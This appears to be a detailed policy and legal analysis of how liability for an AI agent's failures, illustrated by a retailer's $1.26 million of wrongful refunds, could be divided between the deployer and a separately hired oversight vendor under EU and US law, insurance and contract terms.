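The European Commission's *Article 25* comes closest to covering oversight vendors. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company supplying tools, services or components that are "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the EU AI Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

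If the software firm builds the vendor's approval service into its recruiting agent, the two companies need such an agreement. If the retailer adds the service later, it is much less clear whether the firm and the vendor need one. The service is arguably "used" in the agent, but the software firm might not know the vendor exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, which reproduces the lawmakers' explanation, describes tools and services that the provider incorporates into its system. That suggests the article was not written for services that a deployer adds.

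A retailer that builds its own recruiting agent is a provider, so the oversight vendor must agree in writing to help it comply. If the retailer buys the agent instead, it has no clear right to that agreement, even though it probably knows less about how the agent works.

The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty, but the new clause refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act's list of operators does not include vendors of ordinary approval software. Read literally, the clause might allow a fine for the agent's provider but not for the vendor that refused to cooperate. A vendor whose product is itself an AI system would find it harder to avoid a fine, since it is a provider of that system. The article concerns help with compliance, so it would not require either company to compensate the other for a loss.

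The Commission may clarify some of this in guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which it planned to develop, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission's AI Office can also publish voluntary model contract terms, but the Act describes these as terms between providers and their suppliers, so a deployer that buys oversight separately would have to adapt them.

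### Does an oversight vendor fall into a gap?

The vendor's position under the Act depends on how it came to be involved.

| Vendor's involvement | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The agent's provider builds in the vendor's service | Supplier that needs a written agreement with the provider |
| A deployer adds the service to an agent it bought | No clear role in relation to the agent |
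| The vendor's AI is a safety component of a regulated product | Possibly a provider of a high-risk system, unless the product's manufacturer takes that role |
| The vendor substantially modifies a high-risk agent | New provider of that agent |

The last row could matter after a bad update. A substantial modification includes a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. If an update from the vendor made the recruiting agent treat silence as approval, a regulator might argue that human oversight no longer worked and that the vendor had become the provider. The vendor would reply that it had changed only its own software, not the agent. That argument would be stronger if the two products were sold separately.

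Several legal writers argue that the EU AI Act's categories suit agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the Act tacitly assumes clearly separated roles and fairly stable risks. They call the result a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is fragmented and rules that rely on providers disclosing information don't resolve it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, companies that fine-tune models, integrators and deployers. A vendor hired separately to oversee an agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

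Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why a company using an AI system may not know the system's risks. Suppliers may keep information confidential, or may not realise they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when different companies' products interact. The recruiter's four-line summary is an example, since the agent and the approval service might each work as designed.

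Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under that approach, the oversight vendor would answer for its faulty update and the retailer for its mistyped threshold. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would probably increase the duties of companies like Microsoft, so the funding is little reason to distrust it.

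A deployer keeps its duty to ensure competent oversight of a high-risk agent when a vendor takes over the work, and a regulator can still pursue the deployer if nobody competent oversees the agent. EU banks have a clear legal right to the vendor's help and records under DORA, but other deployers have to negotiate for it.

### Product liability helps patients but not retailers

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines. Some victims will be able to seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product even if the customer uses it over the internet. A connected digital service can be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer integrated it or authorised the connection.

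In the hospital example, an update lets through a dangerous dose of medicine ordered by the agent. If the new rules cover the software, an injured patient generally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused harm, but does not have to prove that the vendor was careless. When a product is meant to prevent damage, courts judging whether it is defective must consider any failure to do so. This could matter a great deal to oversight vendors, because their products are often meant to prevent damage.

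The directive assigns liability in almost the opposite way to the bank rules. The patient could sue the vendor as the manufacturer of its own software, but would not normally have a claim under the directive against the hospital, which only used the software. If the approval service was a component of a defective agent, the patient could also sue the agent's manufacturer, and each company could be liable for the whole loss. Neither company could use a contractual cap on liability against the patient. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so.

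The retailer could not use the directive to recover the money it lost on wrongful refunds, because it is a company and its loss is financial. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A rejected job applicant could not claim for discrimination alone, because the directive does not count it as damage.

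### American law: blaming the AI and blaming the vendor

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. If the retailer's agent leaked a shopper's address, the retailer could argue that the vendor's update was to blame, but not that the agent had acted on its own.

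Colorado's 2024 AI law, like the EU's, centered on two roles, which Colorado called developers and deployers. It required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers postponed the law to June 2026 and have since revised it.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, suggests that existing law can sometimes apply to a vendor without a new legal category. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue Workday as the employers' *agent*, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. The judge reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday's software, which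 recommended some applicants and rejected others.

In May 2025, the judge also let the age discrimination claims proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

An oversight vendor's legal position depends mainly on whether it carries out an employer's instructions or takes part in the employer's decisions. A service that passes each proposed rejection to a recruiter looks more like an e-mail program than a hiring manager. A guardrail that itself decides which applicants to block looks more like Workday's alleged role. A vendor that promises to relieve the retailer of difficult decisions may therefore take on some of the legal risk. But *Mobley* concerns discrimination law, so it would not help the retailer recover money from a vendor that approved bad refunds.

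The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). It was not law as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Because the liability rule targets developers, it probably would not cover a vendor that only passed along approval requests.

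### Singapore's voluntary answer

Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for them and are asked to allocate responsibilities among their own staff and outside companies, including through contracts. It recommends that they choose the points at which a person must approve an action and regularly check that this oversight still works.

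This suits bought oversight better than a simple division between provider and deployer, because a company can name the oversight vendor and list its tasks. The retailer could make the vendor responsible for blocking unanswered requests, and its own head of operations responsible for testing that they stay blocked. But the framework is voluntary, so the vendor could legally refuse those terms. If it did, the retailer would have to find another vendor or keep the agent from handling large refunds.

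## Which division of losses gives both sides a reason to take care?

AI laws and frameworks mostly set out what companies must do, and leave the retailer's contract with the vendor to determine who bears the $1.26 million of wrongful refunds. Economists who study accidents ask which way of dividing such losses would make them rarer, without prevention costing more than it saves.

### The cheapest preventer

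In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that, justice aside, accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents, including the harm, the precautions, the insurance and the cost of running the system. When either party could prevent an accident, he would put the loss on whichever could do so more cheaply, according to Schäfer and Schönenberger's (1998) survey of the economics of liability. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents.

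The principle makes it easy to assign the losses from two of the possible mistakes in the retailer's case. The retailer could have spotted the mistaken $5,000 threshold by reading its own settings, and the vendor could have caught its faulty update by leaving one test request unanswered.

A retailer and its vendor can also bargain with each other, unlike strangers in a car crash. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement whatever the law says. But Schäfer and Schönenberger add that customers must know the risk. A careless supplier then loses business, which gives it a reason to improve even if it never pays for a failure. Without that knowledge, safer products earn nothing extra. Buyers of agent oversight rarely see how a vendor tests its updates, so the market probably rewards careful vendors only weakly.

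The principle is also harder to apply when both sides need to take care. Even good reviewers can't stop a refund that the software never shows them, and good software doesn't help if a manager is too tired to read what it shows.

### What care is worth to the retailer and the vendor

Suppose proper staffing and testing would cost the retailer $15,000 a year, and better checks on updates would cost the vendor $5,000 for this customer. The table shows made-up probabilities of a $1.26 million failure in a given year.

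| Who takes care | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8% | $100,800 | $0 | $100,800 |
| Retailer only | 4% | $50,400 | $15,000 | $65,400 |
| Vendor only | 3% | $37,800 | $5,000 | $42,800 |
| Both | 1% | $12,600 | $20,000 | $32,600 |

The vendor spends less than the retailer and reduces the risk more, so if only one of them could act, it should be the vendor. But once the vendor is careful, another $15,000 spent by the retailer prevents $25,200 of expected loss. The best result therefore requires both to take care.

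The American judge Learned Hand used a similar comparison in 1947 to define negligence. Under his test, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Both companies here would be negligent by that test if they did nothing.

### How the rule changes what they do

**A $60,000 cap.** Assume the vendor pays $60,000 after every failure, which is generous, because a vendor normally pays only if it broke a promise. If the retailer takes care, the vendor can lower its expected bill from $2,400 a year to $600 by taking care too. It would have to spend $5,000 to save $1,800, so it takes no care. The retailer still does, because it bears the other $1.2 million. The total is $65,400, about twice the best result.

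Under **full vendor liability with no defence**, the vendor now takes care, but the retailer gets its money back however badly it staffs approvals, so it saves its $15,000. The total is $42,800.

When **whoever was careless is liable**, a careless vendor would expect to pay $50,400, so the vendor spends the $5,000 on care. The retailer then expects to bear any remaining loss, so it spends $15,000 on care to cut that expected loss from $37,800 to $12,600. Both take care, and the total cost, including the remaining expected loss, is $32,600.

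**Vendor liability unless the retailer was careless.** This rule also leads both sides to take care, but here the vendor bears the remaining $12,600 a year and would probably add it to the price.

A higher cap could also persuade both companies to take care, even if nobody asked who was at fault. In this example, any cap between about $167,000 and $510,000 would do so. Below that range the vendor saves too little by taking care, and above it the retailer does. A cap of ten times the yearly fee, or $600,000, would therefore be too high if the vendor had to pay whatever the cause. It would be less of a problem if it covered only the vendor's own mistakes, because the retailer would still pay for its own. A fixed split can work here because each company either takes care or doesn't. When a company can always take slightly more care, Schäfer and Schönenberger have a good reason to be sceptical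 of fixed splits, since each side saves only part of the loss it prevents and so does too little.

No real company knows its risks this precisely. But the example shows that a cap of one year's fees can be far too low to change a vendor's behaviour, and that unlimited liability isn't always needed to change it.

### When a court can't tell who was careless

Liability for carelessness works only if somebody can prove the carelessness, and the vendor may hold the log. In the example, the vendor has a reason to take care as long as a court would identify its carelessness at least one time in ten. A well-kept log would easily meet that standard, but the chance might fall below one in ten if the vendor could lose its records without consequences. Proof also doesn't help if the $60,000 cap still applies, because even a vendor that is always caught would expect to pay only $2,400 a year.

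One remedy is to increase the damages: Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if only half of victims sue, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care. Another is to hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for dividing liability between people and AI agents, argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

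Making the vendor pay unless the retailer was careless has a similar effect. The court doesn't have to judge the vendor's care, but the vendor needs the log to show that the retailer mistyped the threshold or that its manager approved everything without reading it. If the vendor lost the log, it would often have no defence. This is a good reason to prefer the rule for failures that only the vendor's records can explain.

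### Four views of who should answer

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility". His "Downstream Principle" is that whoever receives a service decides whether to rely on it, and can arrange a second supplier in case the first fails. This fits the retailer's choice of vendor and its plans for an outage, but not an unannounced update. Burgess does hold the provider responsible for serious bugs, and he accepts that negligence could shift the blame. In the example, making the retailer liable for all losses leads to the same $65,400 total as the cap, because the vendor has no financial reason to improve.

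Other scholars would make suppliers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. *Acting with AI* accepts this for an AI system that works as a limited tool and causes harm through a defect. A service that promises to hold each large refund until a named person answers is close to such a tool, so its vendor could reasonably be liable when it fails to hold one. But if the vendor must also pay when the service works as promised and the manager approves everything anyway, the retailer has little reason to hire reviewers. The retailer might also let the agent issue more and larger refunds, since the vendor would bear the risk.

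Management researchers Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, argue for matching accountability to control, because control lets people prevent bad outcomes and accountability motivates them to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little to prevent it. Between two companies, matching accountability to control seems the best of the four views, and it comes closest to the rules that did well in the example. However, Grote and colleagues concede that AI systems that adapt on their own reduce even their creators' control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Control can also be split, as when the vendor sees requests piling up but only the retailer can add reviewers.

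*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on outsiders. It proposes letting a victim recover the whole loss from any party that carelessly deployed or used generative AI. In the paper's experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors in written cases, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 cases analysed, at least part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the AI's user rather than to the company that deployed the AI. Some of this shift occurred because removing one party raises everyone else's share. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift towards victims or users in 26 of 95 cases.

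Joint liability would help a victim when a user who can't pay is blamed for the loss, but not when the victim is blamed. It can also be harsh on a rich defendant. In the researchers' example, a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Colorado's replacement for its AI law instead divides fault in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative share.

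Joint liability would help a shopper whose address leaked, but it doesn't settle who bears the cost of wrongful refunds, because there the retailer is the victim. Nguyen and colleagues expect companies to divide losses among themselves by contract. European data protection law already makes companies jointly liable to victims while dividing the loss between the companies.

### A vendor that can't pay

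The example assumes that the vendor can pay what it owes. Suppose instead that it has assets of $4 million and 200 customers like the retailer, and that one faulty update would hit all 200. Their losses would come to $252 million. Taking care would cost the vendor $5,000 per customer, or $1 million a year. A careless vendor would have a 4% chance of losing its $4 million, an expected cost of only $160,000. Even with unlimited liability, the vendor would save money by being careless and risking bankruptcy.

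Testing is more worthwhile for the vendor if one good test protects every customer. If testing each update cost $100,000 a year in total, even this small company would have a reason to do it. Otherwise, its customers need someone else to back its promises, such as a parent company or an insurer.

### What insurers will cover

For years, many business policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered losses involving it. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that this began to change in January 2026, when ISO, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury under general liability policies. A lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* says insurers have increasingly asked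 state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

These exclusions could matter a lot to a hospital whose agent orders a dangerous dose. They matter less for the retailer's refunds, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to other people, and the retailer lost its own money.

Cyber insurance may not cover the retailer's loss, because most policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, and the retailer's agent used access that the retailer had deliberately given it. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), the head of Armilla AI, which offers AI insurance, says that the harder cases have no conventional attacker. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. Some are discussing exclusions for losses that a single AI platform causes at many companies, and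 some may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event.

Insurers have started to sell policies for this gap. Cowbell launched one in November 2026 for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Lovable, a platform for coding agents, has a safety certification that comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

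Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to combine oversight with insurance. It wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Having to pay for the losses it fails to prevent would give Harbor a strong reason to prevent them. But Harbor has raised $10 million, and eight losses like the retailer's would exceed that unless other insurers shared them. Its customers should also ask who would decide a disputed claim if Harbor's own records were the main evidence.

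Insurance can also weaken the reason to take care. In the example, if the vendor is careful, it is worthwhile for the retailer to spend its own $15,000 on precautions only if it stands to lose at least $750,000. Few customers would want a policy that left them with so much of the loss. An insurer could instead require regular tests and a complete log, or charge careless customers more.

The vendor's insurer may have little reason to make similar demands. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the extent of a company's liability limits how far insurers can act as its regulators. A vendor that owes each customer at most $60,000 needs much less cover than one that could owe each $1.26 million, so its insurer would lose less from a bad update.

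### Does the blame land on the manager?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators used instead misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the equipment that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes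 but says these were a small part of the explanation.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's bad advice. A manager who approves 1,400 refunds on the basis of misleading summaries is in a similar position. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment offers some support. Jurors often shifted part of the AI's blame to its user, though they read short cases online and never deliberated together. Blame can also move the other way. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that people often blame the AI model and overlook the institutions behind it.

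The best reply to Elish's criticism is that an approval means little if the approver never has to answer for it. A manager who had the oven's price on the screen, time to read it and permission to refuse should have to explain approving a $900 refund on a $300 oven. But the retailer's manager lacked both the time and a key fact. Punishing that manager would do little to prevent the next failure, because the manager couldn't rewrite the summaries or hire a colleague. Employers usually pay for employees' honest mistakes, so the manager mainly risks losing a job and a reputation.

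### Can a company buy oversight just to avoid blame?

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, accuses companies of buying oversight to protect themselves from liability. It says the software produces a clean report, the company presents it as proof of care, and the regulator accepts it without anyone checking whether it is true. The piece compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for their own ratings. It also warns that oversight software built on the same AI models as the agents may miss the same errors the agents do.

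The piece offers no measurements. One law firm's filing of invented citations doesn't prove that human review can't work, though the piece treats it as proof. The concern about shared blind spots applies to guardrails that use language models, but hardly to a fixed rule that holds every refund above $500. The comparison with credit ratings is also weak for the retailer, which buys oversight partly to protect its own money and would gain nothing from a false report.

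The accusation is more convincing when the harm falls on outsiders, such as job applicants whom an agent wrongly rejects. Suppose the yearly losses in the example fell on outsiders, and a court accepted the deployer's subscription to the vendor's service as sufficient proof of care. The deployer could save its own $15,000 and leave the outsiders with another $25,200 of expected loss. This is likely because, as Schäfer and Schönenberger show, a company will meet a legal standard that is set too low and has no reason to do more.

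Courts and regulators can make purchased oversight less useful as a shield by asking what the company did with the service. A record of the requests its reviewers refused, and of what happened when a test request went unanswered, would be much better evidence that the oversight worked than an invoice, which shows only that the company paid.

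## How could responsibility be assigned for approvals, blocking and records?

An unanswered test request is good evidence of whether an approval service works, but someone has to send the request and keep the result. A company that buys oversight therefore needs to decide, before anything goes wrong, who does each task and who pays if the evidence is missing. Several organisations have published charts of who does what in an AI system, but none of the charts includes a clear role for a company that oversees an agent it neither built nor runs.

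### Charts without an oversight vendor

A Microsoft chart from September 2024 divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built around it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may leave some controls for the customer to set. The chart shows only two parties, the customer and the provider. Microsoft was still using it in June 2026 in slides about agents.

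Microsoft's own products no longer fit this chart. Microsoft (2026) offers Agent 365 to customers whose agents run on Amazon's or Google's platforms, so a retailer could have two providers, Google and Microsoft. According to Microsoft, Agent 365 supplies identity, policy and monitoring controls but "doesn't enforce runtime behavior". The retailer would have to find out which company, if any, stops a forbidden refund.

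AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* divides responsibility for the agent platform between Amazon and its customers, as Amazon usually does for cloud services. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four groups by how freely they act. For agents that need human approval for every important change, AWS recommends a second login step for approvers, a cryptographic signature on each decision, and approvals that expire. The retailer's agent belongs in two groups, because it needs approval for refunds above $500 but not for smaller ones. AWS lists the controls each group needs but doesn't assign them to particular companies.

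The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, comes a little closer. It has five roles, including an "orchestrated service provider" that integrates and governs AI models for businesses. An oversight vendor does some of that governing but doesn't integrate the models. In June 2026 the group added an "Agent Owner" role in its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). The Agent Owner has ultimate accountability for everything an agent does and cannot delegate it. The retailer would be the obvious owner of its refund agent, but that doesn't determine what its oversight vendor is responsible for.

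The most detailed chart is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group. CoSAI wants "exactly one accountable party per component". In its example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing customers' personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks, the platform for keeping customers' systems apart, the application's developer for the guardrails, and the deployer for deciding which data the chatbot could reach.

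CoSAI also divides responsibility for human approval sensibly. The customer decides when people must step in and who is told about problems, and the agent platform's provider supplies the software for this. But none of CoSAI's eight roles is a separate oversight vendor. And for the most independent agents, CoSAI breaks its own rule by having the platform provider and the application's developer share accountability. It leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts.

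*Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis by the technology news company SiliconANGLE, considers mistakes by the oversight software itself, such as cutting off legitimate access. It makes the vendor responsible for safe, tested defaults and reliable records, and the customer responsible for deciding what the agent should achieve and how much authority it gets. The two agree approval thresholds together. SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients, but this division of responsibility doesn't obviously favour vendors. The analysis leaves who pays to contracts and the law.

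### A proposed matrix

The table below is a new proposal for the retailer and its vendor, and no regulator or industry body has adopted it. It assumes that the retailer writes the rules and the vendor runs the software. The last column lists the main model for each row.

| Task | Who performs it | Who checks it | Evidence | Who bears the loss if the evidence is missing | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
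| Write the policy | Retailer | A second person at the retailer | Dated, signed copy of the rules | Retailer | US rule for brokers |
| Choose approvers | Retailer | The manager responsible for the agent | Names, powers and workloads | Retailer | EU AI Act |
| Deliver requests | Vendor | Retailer, with test requests | What the approver saw, and the signed answer | Vendor | CoSAI, AWS |
| Set the response to silence | Retailer chooses, vendor applies | Retailer, by ignoring a test request | Dated record of the choice | Vendor | Cloud disputes |
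| Block actions | Vendor | Retailer, with forbidden test actions | Decision on each action | Vendor | US rule for brokers |
| Cover every route | Retailer | Both, by comparing lists monthly | Matching lists of payment connections | Retailer | Card security |
| Write the record | Vendor | Retailer, against its bank records | An entry for each action and its outcome | Vendor | Card security |
| Keep the record | Vendor, with a copy at the retailer | Retailer, by counting entries daily | Two matching copies | Vendor; both if the retailer lost its copy too | Card security, bank rules |
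| Hand it over | Vendor | Retailer, with a yearly trial | Complete, readable export | Vendor | DORA |
| Report failures | Whoever finds one | The other company | Dated notice | Whoever stayed silent | Card security, DORA |

The column on missing evidence sets a starting assumption. A company that can't produce the evidence for its task bears the loss that the evidence might have explained, unless it can show otherwise that its task wasn't the cause. The contract still caps what the vendor pays. A company that skips a check bears part of the loss if the check would have caught the fault.

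The row on reporting failures follows a card-security rule reproduced in WithPCI's *10.7.2 Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed*. The rule requires companies to detect, report and deal promptly with failures of important controls, including logging. A weekend of missing log entries would count as a failure, even if no refund had gone wrong.

The models conflict in several places. American brokers must keep control of their limits, while drug companies can transfer almost any trial duty in writing. The matrix follows the broker rule for the policy and leaves it with the retailer, because the vendor doesn't know what an oven costs. Cloud providers usually leave default settings to the customer, but under the matrix the vendor can't start the service until the retailer has chosen what happens when an approval request goes unanswered.

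Naming a single accountable party, as CoSAI does, is also hard to reconcile with European data protection law, which can make both companies liable to a victim for the whole loss. The matrix only divides losses between the retailer and the vendor, so a shopper whose address leaked could still claim the full amount from either.

Card-security logs must be kept for at least 12 months and the EU AI Act's logs for at least six months, while data protection law discourages keeping personal details longer than necessary. Keeping the log for a year would satisfy both minimums. The retailer could replace shoppers' names with order numbers, since it doesn't need the names to show who approved a refund.

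### Contract terms that would make it work

The matrix has little force unless the contract refers to it. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes terms that lawyers are developing for agents, such as duties to keep audit logs and to warn of material changes to the model. It also says vendors may prefer to divide duties according to who controls each process. The matrix divides them in roughly this way, so vendors will probably object less to the tasks than to the financial terms.

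The vendor could give customers 14 days' notice of any update that might weaken a control, including a change to default settings. Its engineers would resist this because it would slow releases. Urgent security fixes need an exception that lets the vendor give notice within a day of release.

The clause should cover new settings as well as changed ones. In June 2026 AWS's Bedrock service began offering two Anthropic models only to customers who agreed to share their prompts and the models' answers with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, an angry opinion piece, complains that AWS gave security teams no warning, although one command could opt in a whole account. It also says AWS published instructions for blocking the opt-in only after the launch. Customers did have to opt in, but an employee could have done so before the security team knew the setting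 existed.

The retailer needs permission to test the live service by sending forbidden refunds and unanswered requests through it from a dummy account. Each test takes a few minutes of staff time. The retailer's own finance team may object most, because it has to keep the fake refunds out of the accounts. For agents that work under approval or close supervision, CoSAI recommends testing people's power to intervene every three months. Quarterly tests are too rare for a vendor that updates its software every week, because a fault could last for a dozen releases. An automatic test after every update would be better.

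Customers also need to test whether they can stop an agent. Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an agent even if the vendor disagrees. That right is of little use if the product has no switch. When SiliconANGLE asked CrowdStrike's AJ Shipley about one, he said the company had no general kill switch, as he understood the question. He recommended limiting the agent's permissions instead, which is sensible but doesn't help much once an agent is misusing a permission it needs.

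**The retailer could keep a copy of the log where the vendor can't access it.** WithPCI's *10.3.3 Audit log files, including those for external-facing technologies* reproduces the card industry's requirement to back up logs promptly to a secure internal server or to media that are hard to alter. AWS suggests a separate archive account with storage that nobody can overwrite. Text entries take up little space, so the main expense is setting up and checking the connection. The retailer's privacy staff may resist a second copy of customers' data, and a vendor that charges extra for exports would lose some income.

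**Audit rights.** Sending its own auditors would cost the retailer far too much for a $60,000 service. It could accept one yearly audit shared by all the vendor's customers and keep the right to inspect original records after a serious failure. Vendors will worry about exposing other customers' data, which is a fair reason to use an independent auditor but not to refuse access altogether.

The contract could raise the cap on the vendor's liability from $60,000 to $600,000 for four failures: approving unanswered requests, allowing actions that the rules forbid, leaving required facts out of a request, and losing the log. Ordinary defects would stay under the lower cap.

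The probabilities invented for the earlier example can be used to estimate what this might cost. Under the low cap, a vendor that takes no care expects to pay the retailer $2,400 a year. Under the higher cap, it would spend $5,000 on care and expect to pay at most $6,000, even if every remaining failure were its fault. If it passed on the whole increase, the retailer's fee would rise by $8,600, or about 14%, while the expected loss from bad refunds would fall from $50,400 a year to $12,600. The retailer should accept this, though its purchasing department may notice only the higher fee. A small vendor would also need insurance, because one update could leave it owing the capped amount to all its customers at once.

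The exit terms would require the vendor to continue the service for 90 days after the contract ends and to hand over the complete log. The vendor will resist working for a customer that has stopped paying, so the retailer could deposit three months' fees, or $15,000, in advance. These terms would prevent the vendor from switching off oversight during a billing dispute.

### The five causes, decided

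Under these terms, the retailer's $1.26 million loss would fall as follows. The second column assumes standard terms like HiddenLayer's.

| Cause | Vendor pays under standard terms | Vendor pays under the proposal | Retailer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Mistyped threshold | Nothing | Nothing | $1.26 million |
| (b) Update approves unanswered requests | Up to $60,000 | $600,000 | $660,000 |
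| (c) Manager misled by summaries | Probably nothing | $300,000 if the vendor wrote them | $960,000 |
| (d) Unlinked payment connection | Nothing | Nothing | $1.26 million |
| (e) Missing log | Probably nothing | $600,000, unless other records clear it | $660,000 |

The retailer remains responsible for the mistyped threshold and the unlinked connection, because it wrote the policy and it alone knew all its payment connections. If the vendor had failed to send its monthly list of connected systems, that would have been an ordinary breach, with liability capped at $60,000.

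The faulty update is the vendor's mistake, and giving notice of it wouldn't excuse an error the notice didn't mention. If the vendor had announced that silence would count as approval and the retailer had agreed in writing, the retailer would be responsible for that choice.

Responsibility for the misleading summaries is the hardest to assign. If the contract required each request to show the price the customer had paid, and the vendor's software left it out, the vendor failed to deliver a proper request. But the retailer gave one manager 1,400 requests in a weekend, so it would be reasonable to split responsibility equally. If the retailer's own agent wrote the summaries, the vendor would owe nothing for them, and the retailer would have to seek compensation from whoever built the agent.

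The contract has to specify whether the cap applies before or after the companies divide the blame. If it applies afterwards, $1.26 million is halved to $630,000 and then capped at $600,000, so the retailer receives as much as if it had done nothing wrong. Applying the cap first gives the retailer half of $600,000, or $300,000, which leaves it with a reason to hire a second approver.

These figures assume that the retailer recovers nothing from the shoppers. It should try, and it is the right company to decide which refunds to reverse. SiliconANGLE points out that undoing everything that happened during a failure can destroy legitimate work, and in this case some shoppers had a broken oven and deserved their refunds.

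### Who should lose when the log is missing?

The usual rule leaves the burden of proof on the company that claims the money. Suppose the weekend's log is missing and a court thinks the other four causes are equally likely. The retailer can't show that the vendor's update was probably the cause, so it gets nothing. It would lose every such case, even though the update would be the cause in one in four of them.

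If the keeper of the log bears the burden of proof, the vendor pays in all of those cases unless it can clear itself. That result is also often wrong, but the vendor can avoid it by keeping the log, which the retailer pays it to do. Under the usual rule, a vendor is better off without a log that would prove an update was faulty.

Existing rules also differ on who bears the burden of producing evidence. A customer fails its card-security assessment when its supplier can't produce evidence, while European data protection law makes the supplier prove that it wasn't responsible. The judge in the Heartland case refused to penalise Trustwave for discarding its working papers. A retailer that wants the burden on the vendor should therefore write that into the contract.

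Vendors can fairly object that they might pay $600,000 for the retailer's typing mistake. The signed copy of the rules largely resolves this problem. If it shows a threshold of $5,000, the vendor can prove the cause without any records from the weekend. The vendor's release records might also show that it released no update.

The cap on what the vendor owes should be the same for a missing log as for a proven bad update. If a bad update cost the vendor $600,000 and a missing log cost it $300,000, the vendor could save $300,000 by losing the log. Deliberately destroying a log should remove the cap altogether. Equal caps wouldn't make the retailer careless. With the earlier figures and a careful vendor, paying for proper staffing remains worthwhile for the retailer unless it expects the log to be missing after more than 85% of failures.

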